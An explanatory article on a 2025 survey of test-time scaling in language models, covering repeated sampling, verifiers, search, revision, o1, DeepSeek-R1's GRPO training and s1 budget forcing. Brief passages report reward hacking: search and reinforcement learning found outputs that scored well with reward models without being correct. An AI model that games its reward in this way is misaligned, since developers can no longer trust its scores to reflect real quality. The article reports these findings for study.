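# The 2025 survey of test-time scaling in language models: "What, How, Where, and How Well?"

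## The survey's subject and the early evidence, 2022 to August 2024

Test-time scaling means using more computation while a language model answers a question, to improve the answer. The model may write out its reasoning at length, attempt the same problem hundreds of times, or revise a first draft. These procedures are quite different, and Hariri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* against treating them as interchangeable.

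Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to organize the field in *What, How, Where, and How Well?*. Qiyuan Zhang was a doctoral student at City University of Hong Kong, and Fuyuan Lyu worked at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal. Their collaborators came from Renmin University of China, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Salesforce, Macquarie University, Stanford and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The title refers to the survey's four questions: what form the extra computation takes, how to produce it, which tasks to use it on, and how well it works.

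The authors posted the survey as a preprint on 31 March 2025 and revised it on 16 April and 4 May. The second revision moved *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* to the front of the title, before the four questions. Zhang's undated CV lists the survey as under review at COLM 2025, a conference on language modelling. It seems to have stayed a preprint, since *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still cites it as one. Ji, Li and colleagues had already covered much of the same material in January 2025 in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, though as late as June they too wrote that the field lacked comprehensive surveys.

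Zhang, Lyu and colleagues ran no experiments, so the evidence comes from the studies they classify. The most important early studies date from 2022 to August 2024.

### Two places to spend computation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time. Each token requires a pass through the whole network. By a common approximation, training a model with *N* parameters (its adjustable numbers) on *D* tokens takes 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and generating *D* tokens takes 2*ND*. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, training takes about 5 × 10²² operations and a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.6 × 10¹³, so training uses as much computation as some three billion answers. The developer does this training once, but every question the model answers requires further computation.

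For years, computation used in training got nearly all the attention. Lyu and Zhang, in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, the slides for a talk on the survey, call 2020 to 2024 the age of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. They hold that gains from pretraining then gradually slowed, but their support is thin: a blog post from April 2024 and a speech that December by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, at least offers an explanation: developers were running out of high-quality internet text while the computation they needed kept growing. Researchers could directly test the separate question of whether extra computation at answering time improves results.

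### Chain of thought, voting and verifiers

The simplest way to make a model compute more before it answers is to have it write more. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its intermediate steps. Sufficiently large models then wrote out steps of their own, called a chain of thought. With eight examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, beating a specially trained version of GPT-3 that also used a verifier.

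Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) added voting. Under the usual "greedy" decoding, a model always picks the most likely next token, so it follows a single line of reasoning. Self-consistency instead draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities to produce varied reasoning paths, then takes the most common final answer. The method needs no further training or second model, and it improved on plain chain-of-thought prompting for all four language models tested.

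A verifier chooses among answers by checking or scoring them. Some verifiers are close to exact. The proof checker for Lean, a language for formal mathematics, accepts only valid proofs, and unit tests run a program to see whether it gives the expected output. A word problem in ordinary English has no such checker, so researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate whether an answer is right. A process reward model scores every step of an answer. Generating *N* answers and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-*N*.

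### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 65% after 10 attempts and 99.5% after 50. With *p* = 0.001, the chance is only 5% after 50 attempts, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. With *p* = 0, the chance stays at zero regardless of the number of attempts.

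Coverage, or pass@k, is the average of this quantity over all the problems in a test, so it doesn't show how the chance of success varies between problems. A model that scores 10% on single attempts might have a one-in-ten chance on every problem, or it might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest. With fifty attempts per problem, coverage would be 99.5% in the first case and still 10% in the second.

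Nobody observes *p* directly. Putting the measured success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average for *k* above 1, because (1 − *p*)^*k* is a convex function of *p*. Researchers therefore use an estimator from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code. They draw *N* samples for each problem, count the correct ones, *C*, and compute for that problem

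$$1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct sample. If 2 of 10 samples are correct and *k* is 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, compared with 49% from the naive formula.

All this assumes that someone can recognise the right answer when it appears. Voting can't, because it only picks the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time, twenty samples will contain the right answer with probability 99.9%. But as the number of samples grows, the common wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote, and voting's accuracy on this problem falls towards zero. If the right answer still had 30% and no wrong answer had more than 10%,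 voting would work well. With more samples, voting's score on a whole test therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is right.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, which appeared in July 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues studied how much repeated attempts help in practice. They gave two of Meta's open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: 128 problems from GSM8K, 128 from the harder MATH collection, 130 mathematics problems to prove in Lean, and programming contest problems from CodeContests. The fifth task was SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must fix real GitHub issues by editing the code. Each attempt at this task is a long exchange between the model and its tools, so they stopped at 250 attempts per issue and used a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

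Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because an issue counts towards the 56% if any of the 250 patches passes the benchmark's grading tests, and a programmer with a new bug often has no such tests yet. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same patch for 11.3% of the issues, which favours systems that get more attempts. Brown and colleagues found similar results after removing those issues.

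Small models made the most surprising gains. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. It is unclear how much of Pythia's 57% reflects reasoning, because a MATH answer counts as correct if the final result matches, and a model with 10,000 tries has many chances to get there by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers and judged over 90% of them sound, but those came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems, so they don't settle the question for Pythia. On CodeContests, every Pythia model scored zero after 10,000 attempts, which is what the formula gives when *p* is zero or close to it.

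The coverage curves had a regular shape. For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit coverage *c* after *k* samples with

$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b})$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Both are negative when coverage climbs towards 100%. The fit was poor in places, most visibly on the Lean problems. The regularity is odd at first sight, because on any single problem the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with *k*, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to the mix of problems. After *k* attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*. If a test has a long tail of very hard problems, whose number thins out as a power of *p*, the unsolved share falls as a power of *k*. The curve is thus a fact about how difficulty is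 spread over a test as much as about the model, and a different set of problems can bend it. The same reasoning let Schaeffer and colleagues forecast the exponent with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With total computation fixed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

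Selecting a correct answer was harder than generating one. GSM8K and MATH have no automatic checker, so Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, best-of-*N* with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model had produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the best method failed to select one for more than half of them. Voting stalled because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples never wins a vote. Scoring with the reward model could in principle have identified such answers, but it didn't. This result covers only one reward model from 2024, and later tests of selection rules gave more mixed results.

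In *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling*, Chung and colleagues (2025) report that models specially trained for reasoning often produce less varied answers, which limits the gain from repeated sampling. For such a model, *p* in the formula would be near 0 or 1 on more problems, and extra attempts help little in either case.

### Spending a fixed budget well

Brown and colleagues had used the simplest method, running the same prompt repeatedly with no communication between attempts. A month later, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a limited computation budget. They tested one model, Google's PaLM 2-S*, on 500 test questions from MATH, and compared two ways of improving on independent attempts.

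One method was search with a process reward model. In beam search, the model proposes several first steps, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the best. The model then proposes several continuations of each of those, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. Beam search clearly beat best-of-*N* at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often ended up doing worse. A variant that looked several steps ahead before scoring used more computation per step and generally did worse for the same total computation. Snell and colleagues attributed this to exploitation of the reward model, in which a strong search finds text that scores well without being right. Some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only a step or two long.

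The other way was revision. Prompting a model to correct its own mistakes worked badly, so Snell and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2-S* on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy kept improving over successive revisions, even beyond the four it had trained on. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, because in training it had never seen a correct answer among the earlier attempts. They therefore chose an answer from the whole chain, by voting or with a verifier, instead of taking the last revision. With this selection, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of parallel attempts.

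The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five bins by the model's success rate. On the two easiest bins, beam search got worse as its budget grew, and pure revision did best. Beam search beat best-of-*N* on the third and fourth. On harder questions, revision worked best when the model made several independent attempts and revised each one. No method made much progress on the hardest bin.

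They then picked the best setting for each bin on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. With revisions, this adaptive policy beat best-of-*N* with a quarter of the computation, using 64 samples against 256. With search, it nearly matched best-of-*N*, using 16 samples against 64. But the comparison left out the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question, more than ten times the 192 saved with revisions. They acknowledged this and named less computation-heavy estimates of difficulty as future work. The fourfold saving is therefore best read as what a policy could gain if it knew each question's difficulty without extra computation.

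#### Against a larger model

The result that drew most attention set PaLM 2-S* against a model with about 14 times as many parameters, at equal total computation. The accounting goes as follows. If the small model costs *X* to pretrain and *Y* to run, a model *M* times larger costs *M*(*X* + *Y*). The small model has already used *X*, which leaves *MY* + (*M* − 1)*X* for answering. By the approximations above, *X*/*Y* is 3/*R*, where *R* is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it saw in pretraining. The small model can therefore multiply its computation per answer by

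$$M+\frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

Snell and colleagues used three values of *R*. For *M* = 14, the small model gets about 258 times its normal computation per answer when *R* is 0.16, 63 times when *R* is 0.79, and 16 times when *R* is 22. The multiple falls because the computation saved by skipping the extra pretraining is divided among more answers when a model is heavily used.

In the results, the small model with extra computation generally did better on easy and medium questions, or when *R* was low. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions, or when *R* was high. The abstract limits the small model's advantage to problems on which it already has a "somewhat non-trivial" success rate. If it almost never succeeds on a problem, more attempts and more search will rarely find a correct answer.

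The comparison has other limits. The larger model gave one greedy answer per question, with no additional test-time computation. The small model's policy relied on difficulty bins that used the correct answers. The larger model also had more parameters but no more training data, which is only one way to use a larger pretraining budget. These limits don't overturn the finding, but the experiment supports a much narrower claim than "a small model can beat one 14 times its size." When Snell and colleagues published the paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, they added "for Reasoning" to the title and limited the fourfold saving to mathematical reasoning in the new abstract.

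Later work still adapted the method to the problem, but found that the best strategy depended on more than difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that it also varied with the model and the process reward model. With the right strategy, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on the same 500 MATH questions. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over thirty billion tokens to compare strategies on eight open models and four datasets, and found that no single strategy was best in every case.

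The larger change was in how models were trained. PaLM 2-S* could revise its work only after special training, and a separate verifier still had to pick the answer. Snell and colleagues expected future models to learn such skills during ordinary training. Within weeks, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

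## Models trained to reason at length, September 2024 to March 2025

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 in the post *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The company trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when one failed.

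The post's main evidence was two charts of o1's single-attempt accuracy, one against the computation used in reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used for answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The computation axes were logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the computation by the same factor.

OpenAI tested the models on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high school students, in which answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3% and o1 solved 74.4%. A majority vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o to 13.4% and o1 to 83.3%. Ranking 1,000 answers from o1 with a learned scoring function raised its score to 93%. Brown and colleagues had found that selection stopped improving at around 100 samples, so OpenAI evidently had a better scorer, a better set of answers to choose from, or both.

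OpenAI withheld most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work. It did not publish the algorithm, the training data, the size of the model or the amount of computation behind the charts, and it did not explain how it varied the computation used for answering. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, so it avoided training the model to make that text acceptable, and it did not want users to see the text without such training. It also cited competitive advantage.

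### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability, along with its weights and an account of its training. Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues published that account as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A revised version appeared in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

DeepSeek's first R1 model, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it only by reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. But the base model's pretraining text had already included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

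The rewards came from fixed rules. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and programs had to pass test cases. Answers also earned a reward for keeping the reasoning between two set markers. The rules did not score the length of the reasoning or the quality of its steps. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models here because a model in long training tends to exploit them, as search had done in Snell and colleagues' experiments. They later saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. But rules can grade only some kinds of problem, and the team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

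The learning algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the current model writes a group of *G* answers, here 16, and each receives a reward *r*. The algorithm gives answer *i* an "advantage," which measures how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all of them follow the format. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. Training then adjusts the model to increase

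$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big]$$

Here *ρ* is the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Increasing the expression makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Clipping removes the benefit of changing a probability by much more than a fraction *ε* in one update. *D* estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.

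PPO, an older algorithm, judges answers using a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. This is hard when the model may reverse its conclusion thousands of tokens later. GRPO uses the group average instead. In a test on MATH problems, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less computing power.

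If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal about which answers to prefer. When the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, only about 15% of groups contain a correct answer. Like repeated sampling, this kind of training therefore needs the model to already have some chance of success.

During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The January 2025 version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0%.) Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. Words such as "wait," "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. The team also contributed to the growth by doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped.

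### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To build R1, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning. The first set of a few thousand examples came largely from R1-Zero. The team kept its correct, readable answers, then had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. The second set had about 600,000 reasoning examples, sampled from the partly trained model and mostly filtered for correctness, and about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.

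| Model | Training step | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Base model trained on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Base model retrained on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
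| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

R1 did much better than R1-Zero on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AlpacaEval, which gives models general requests and measures how often a judge model prefers their answers. The extra training stages added little in mathematics. R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but on a Chinese national contest from 2024 it scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%.

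Training on the 800,000 examples also improved other models. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 72.6% on AIME after this training, which is called distillation. The same model reached only 47.0% when trained directly with reinforcement learning. A smaller model could apparently learn to reason at length by imitation, and the next question was how many examples it needed.

### s1 and budget forcing

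In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model write a solution to each. They then removed badly formatted questions and most of those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long solutions. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct by their own grading. They kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

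Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, not counting the computation Google used to train the model that wrote the solutions. Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. Training on 1,000 random questions from the cleaned pool gave 36.7%, so the selection seems to have mattered.

Muennighoff and colleagues also introduced budget forcing, a way to control how long the trained model, s1-32B, reasons. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait," and the model continues reasoning. In their example, s1-32B first counts two r's in "raspberry," then rereads the word after a "Wait" and finds three.

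Lengthening the reasoning raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. That difference could easily be chance. When models trained on two different datasets differed by one problem on the same test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 percentage points. The gain stopped growing by about the sixth "Wait," and blocking the end-of-reasoning marker too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

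Muennighoff and colleagues also concluded that sequential scaling is more effective than parallel scaling, but their comparison can't support this. The sequential results came from s1-32B, while the parallel results came from majority voting with the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on the 1,000 examples. The gap between them therefore reflects both the training and the method. When they applied parallel methods to s1-32B, running 16 attempts guided by a process reward model scaled better than asking for longer reasoning, partly because 12 of the 30 problems overflowed the model's maximum text length at the longest setting.

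#### Control and Scaling

The *s1* paper also proposed measures for comparing such methods, and Zhang, Lyu and colleagues adopted two of them in their survey. Both apply to a set of runs on one test with different token budgets. Control is the share of runs whose actual token use stays within the limits set in advance. Budget forcing scored 100%, whereas stating a token limit in the prompt scored 40%, because the model couldn't count its own tokens reliably. Scaling is the average slope over all pairs of runs. For *n* runs in order of length, where *t* is the number of tokens a run uses and *f* is its accuracy, it equals

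$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{f_j-f_i}{t_j-t_i}$$

If a model scores 30%, 40% and 44% with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the slopes are 10 points per 1,000 tokens between the first and second runs, 4.7 between the first and third, and 2 between the second and third. Their average is about 5.6.

The Scaling score depends heavily on which token budgets the experimenter picks. Adding a run that stops the same model at 500 tokens and scores 10% would raise Scaling to 14.4, though the model is no better. A method can also have a steep slope but low accuracy. In the *s1* paper, a prompt asking for either short or long thinking scored 25 on Scaling, based on only two runs, against 15 for budget forcing, but its best accuracy was 36.7%.

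### Does forcing a model to reason longer help?

Wu (2025) tested the two halves of budget forcing separately in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*. Wu first cut reasoning short at various limits in s1-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models that had no training on long reasoning. In all four, accuracy rose with the number of tokens. This happens because problems need solutions of different lengths, and each lower limit cuts off more of them before the model has finished. The same effect accounted for most of the slope in *s1*. Such a curve can help a user balance accuracy against token use, but it isn't evidence that the model can exceed its normal performance.

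Adding "Wait" did little. With s1-32B, accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, as the model kept switching its answer to one problem. Wu also ran four other models three times each. Adding "Wait" twice raised each model's average accuracy by 0 to 3.3 points. After the first "Wait", 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same, and the models often just repeated their earlier solutions. No average fell, so the harm was small too, but a user cannot know at which "Wait" to stop.

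Wu contrasted this with R1-Zero, whose accuracy rose as it learned to write longer answers. The contrast is imperfect because the points on R1-Zero's curve come from different stages of training. The model changed along with the length of its answers, so the curve can't show how much of the improvement came from length.

Five months before Wu's paper, *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined the lengths that models choose for themselves. It tested R1, several smaller models distilled from it, Alibaba's QwQ, and LIMO, which was trained on a small set of long solutions. Each model answered every question five times, and the study sorted each set of five answers by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate, and on the same question correct answers were shorter on average than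 wrong ones.

Errors may cause the extra length, because a model that starts down a wrong path has to backtrack. Muennighoff and colleagues explained a similar pattern in s1-32B this way. To test whether length itself causes errors, Zeng and colleagues prompted the models to continue for 40 more steps on 90 AIME problems. QwQ and the smallest distilled model got steadily worse, while LIMO and two larger distilled models improved at first and then fluctuated. Every model corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong answers.

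For the same number of tokens, independent attempts increased coverage much more than continued revision did, for both QwQ and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. Zeng and colleagues then tried to use the pattern in lengths by dividing each candidate answer's vote count by the logarithm of the average length of the solutions that reached it. With 16 samples on AIME, this added little to an ordinary vote, raising the distilled model's score from 72.9% to 73.8% and lowering QwQ's from 51.3% to 50.9%.

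The revision and parallel sampling tests excluded the full R1 because of its cost. The distilled models in those tests had learned long reasoning by imitation, without reinforcement learning of their own, so their failures may not carry over to R1.

### The gain from training

Even so, training a model to reason at length makes it much better at mathematics. The best comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, though V3's later training was more conventional. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 and R1 scored 79.8%. On the 2025 contest, V3 solved an average of 3.3 of the 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3. Leaked answers can't explain that gap, because the problems came out after R1 was trained.

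It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the extra tokens themselves. Guo and colleagues tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting among 16 answers from GPT-4o used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. However, the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides their reasoning, so a vote among V3's answers would have been a better test.

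In truncation experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME fell when they capped answers below about 16,000 tokens. Wu's curves fell in the same way, so the models need much of the text they write. They don't need all of it, since s1-32B could still answer some problems correctly with only a third of its usual output.

Parallel sampling remains useful after this training. On AIME 2024, voting among 64 answers raised R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of the 64 answers was right for 27 of the 30 problems (90.0% coverage), and the vote picked the right answer for 26.

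## How the survey classifies methods, March to May 2025

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues wanted a common way to describe methods as different as repeated sampling, tree search and reinforcement learning. In the third version of their survey, dated 4 May 2025, they place each method on four axes, one for each question in the survey's title.

### What to scale

In parallel scaling, one or more models write several answers independently, and an aggregation function *A* turns them into one. With *M* models and *k*ₘ answers from model *m*, the output is

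$$\hat{s}=A(s_{1,1},\dots,s_{M,k_M})$$

Success depends on coverage and on whether *A* picks out a right answer.

In sequential scaling, each step builds on the last. If *n*ₜ is the state of the solution after *t* steps and *p* is the problem, then

$$n_{t+1}=R(n_t,p)$$

In chain of thought, *R* adds one more step of reasoning. In Self-Refine, *R* rewrites the whole draft. When the model has broken a problem into parts, *R* can also add the solution to the next part.

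Hybrid scaling keeps a set of candidates, *F*ₜ, and repeatedly extends and prunes it:

$$F_{t+1}=S\Big(\bigcup_{s\in F_t}E(s)\Big)$$

The function *E* extends each candidate in several ways, the union sign pools the results, and *S* keeps the promising ones. After the last round, an aggregation function chooses the answer. The previous two formulas are special cases of this one. The process is sequential if there is one candidate and one extension per round, and parallel if there are many candidates, one extension each and no pruning.

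Internal scaling starts with training. A procedure turns a model *M*₀ into a new model *M*₁, using data that includes long reasoning. The new model then moves from one internal state *z* to the next and decides for itself when to stop:

$$z_{t+1}=f_\theta(z_t),\qquad \text{stop}(z_t)=\pi_\theta(z_t)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters. These two equations fit almost any language model, since ordinary models also generate text token by token and determine when an answer ends. Internal scaling differs in its training, which teaches the model to reason for longer when a problem needs it.

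### How to scale

The second axis separates tuning, which changes the model's parameters in advance, from techniques that apply while the model answers.

The survey divides tuning into supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example solutions, which may come from the model itself or from a stronger one. In STaR, a model writes solutions and trains on those with correct answers, while s1 was trained on solutions from a stronger model. A short round of supervised fine-tuning can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

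Zhang, Lyu and colleagues distinguish four components of methods used at answering time. One is stimulation, which gets the model to produce longer answers or more of them. Budget forcing is one example, and another is Coconut, in which the model reasons in its hidden numerical states without writing the steps as text.

A verifier can check a finished answer (outcome verification) or the steps leading to it (process verification). Process verification can stop a bad line of reasoning early, but the verifier has to detect the mistake without seeing the final answer. The step scores also have to be combined into one score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, their product is 0.29, their minimum is 0.4 and the last score is 0.8. Snell and colleagues used the last score because it worked best in their tests.

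Search decides which partial solutions to extend. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm, repeats four operations: it selects a partial solution, extends it, estimates how well it will turn out, and updates the estimates for the steps that led there. In the common version that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes, the algorithm at state *z* takes the step *a* with the highest value of

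$$Q(z,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(z)}{n(z,a)}}$$

*Q* is the estimated value of the step, *n* counts visits, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for steps that the search has rarely tried, which keeps the algorithm from settling on the first step that looks good.

Aggregation produces the final answer, and the choice of rule can change it. Suppose a model answers "12" three times, with scores of 0.2 each, "15" twice, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and "20" once, with a score of 0.8. Majority voting returns 12, and best-of-*N* returns 20. Weighted best-of-*N*, which adds up the scores for each distinct answer, returns 15. "What, How, Where, and How Well?" divides aggregation into selecting one candidate and fusing several. It counts weighted best-of-*N* as fusion, although that method still returns one of the existing answers. A clearer case of fusion is to have another model write a new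 answer from several candidates.

### Where to scale, and how well

The "where" axis lists task families. Reasoning tasks include mathematics, programming, games, science and medicine. Agentic tasks require a model to act over many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website. A third group covers general exams, open-ended writing, factual questions, judging other models' answers, and problems that include images. The accompanying table of benchmarks is less reliable than the list, because it includes s1 as a benchmark with 1,000 items when those are the questions on which Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model.

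The last axis has four kinds of measure:

- Performance includes pass@1, pass@k, the accuracy of a majority vote, and win rates against another model.
- Efficiency includes the number of tokens, arithmetic operations and memory used.
- Controllability covers how closely a method keeps to a set budget, as in the Control measure from the *s1* paper.
- Scalability covers how much accuracy rises with computation, as in that paper's Scaling measure.

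Some efficiency measures concern the reasoning itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, noticed that reasoning models often start on a workable approach, abandon it and end with a wrong answer. They called this underthinking and measured it over a model's *N* wrong answers:

$$\xi_{UT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{T_i-\hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

A wrong answer scores (*T* − *T̂*)/*T*, where *T* is its length in tokens and *T̂* is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct idea. If a wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and its first correct idea ends at token 200, it scores (1,000 − 200)/1,000, or 0.8. In a real example from Alibaba's QwQ, the first idea was correct and ended at token 411 of 7,681, for a score of 0.946.

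An answer with no correct idea scores 0. A model that gave one such answer and the 1,000-token one would average 0.4. A low score can therefore mean either that a model develops the correct ideas it produces or that it produces none, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

The score also depends on how ideas are judged correct. Wang and colleagues gave each idea, along with the right answer, to two models distilled from R1, and counted the idea as correct if either model was fully confident of finishing the solution from there. In a check on 90 ideas, this method wrongly accepted 18% of the incorrect ones. If such errors were independent, an answer with ten incorrect ideas would have an 87% chance of having at least one accepted. The errors probably aren't independent, but they raise the scores, especially for answers that change direction often.

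On AIME 2024, R1 had an underthinking score of 37.0 out of 100, lower than QwQ's 65.0. But R1 got only eight problems wrong, so its score is an average over eight answers. On the hardest MATH problems, R1 was more accurate than QwQ and had the higher underthinking score.

### Four rows of the main table

The survey's main table classifies 29 methods along the four axes. The rows below cover three familiar methods and a search method from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

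| | Snell and colleagues | Tree of Thoughts | DeepSeek-R1 | s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | Parallel, sequential | Hybrid | Internal | Internal |
| Tuning | None | None | Warmup; GRPO with rule-based rewards | Distillation |
| Stimulation | None | Prompt for next steps; repeated sampling | None | Budget forcing |
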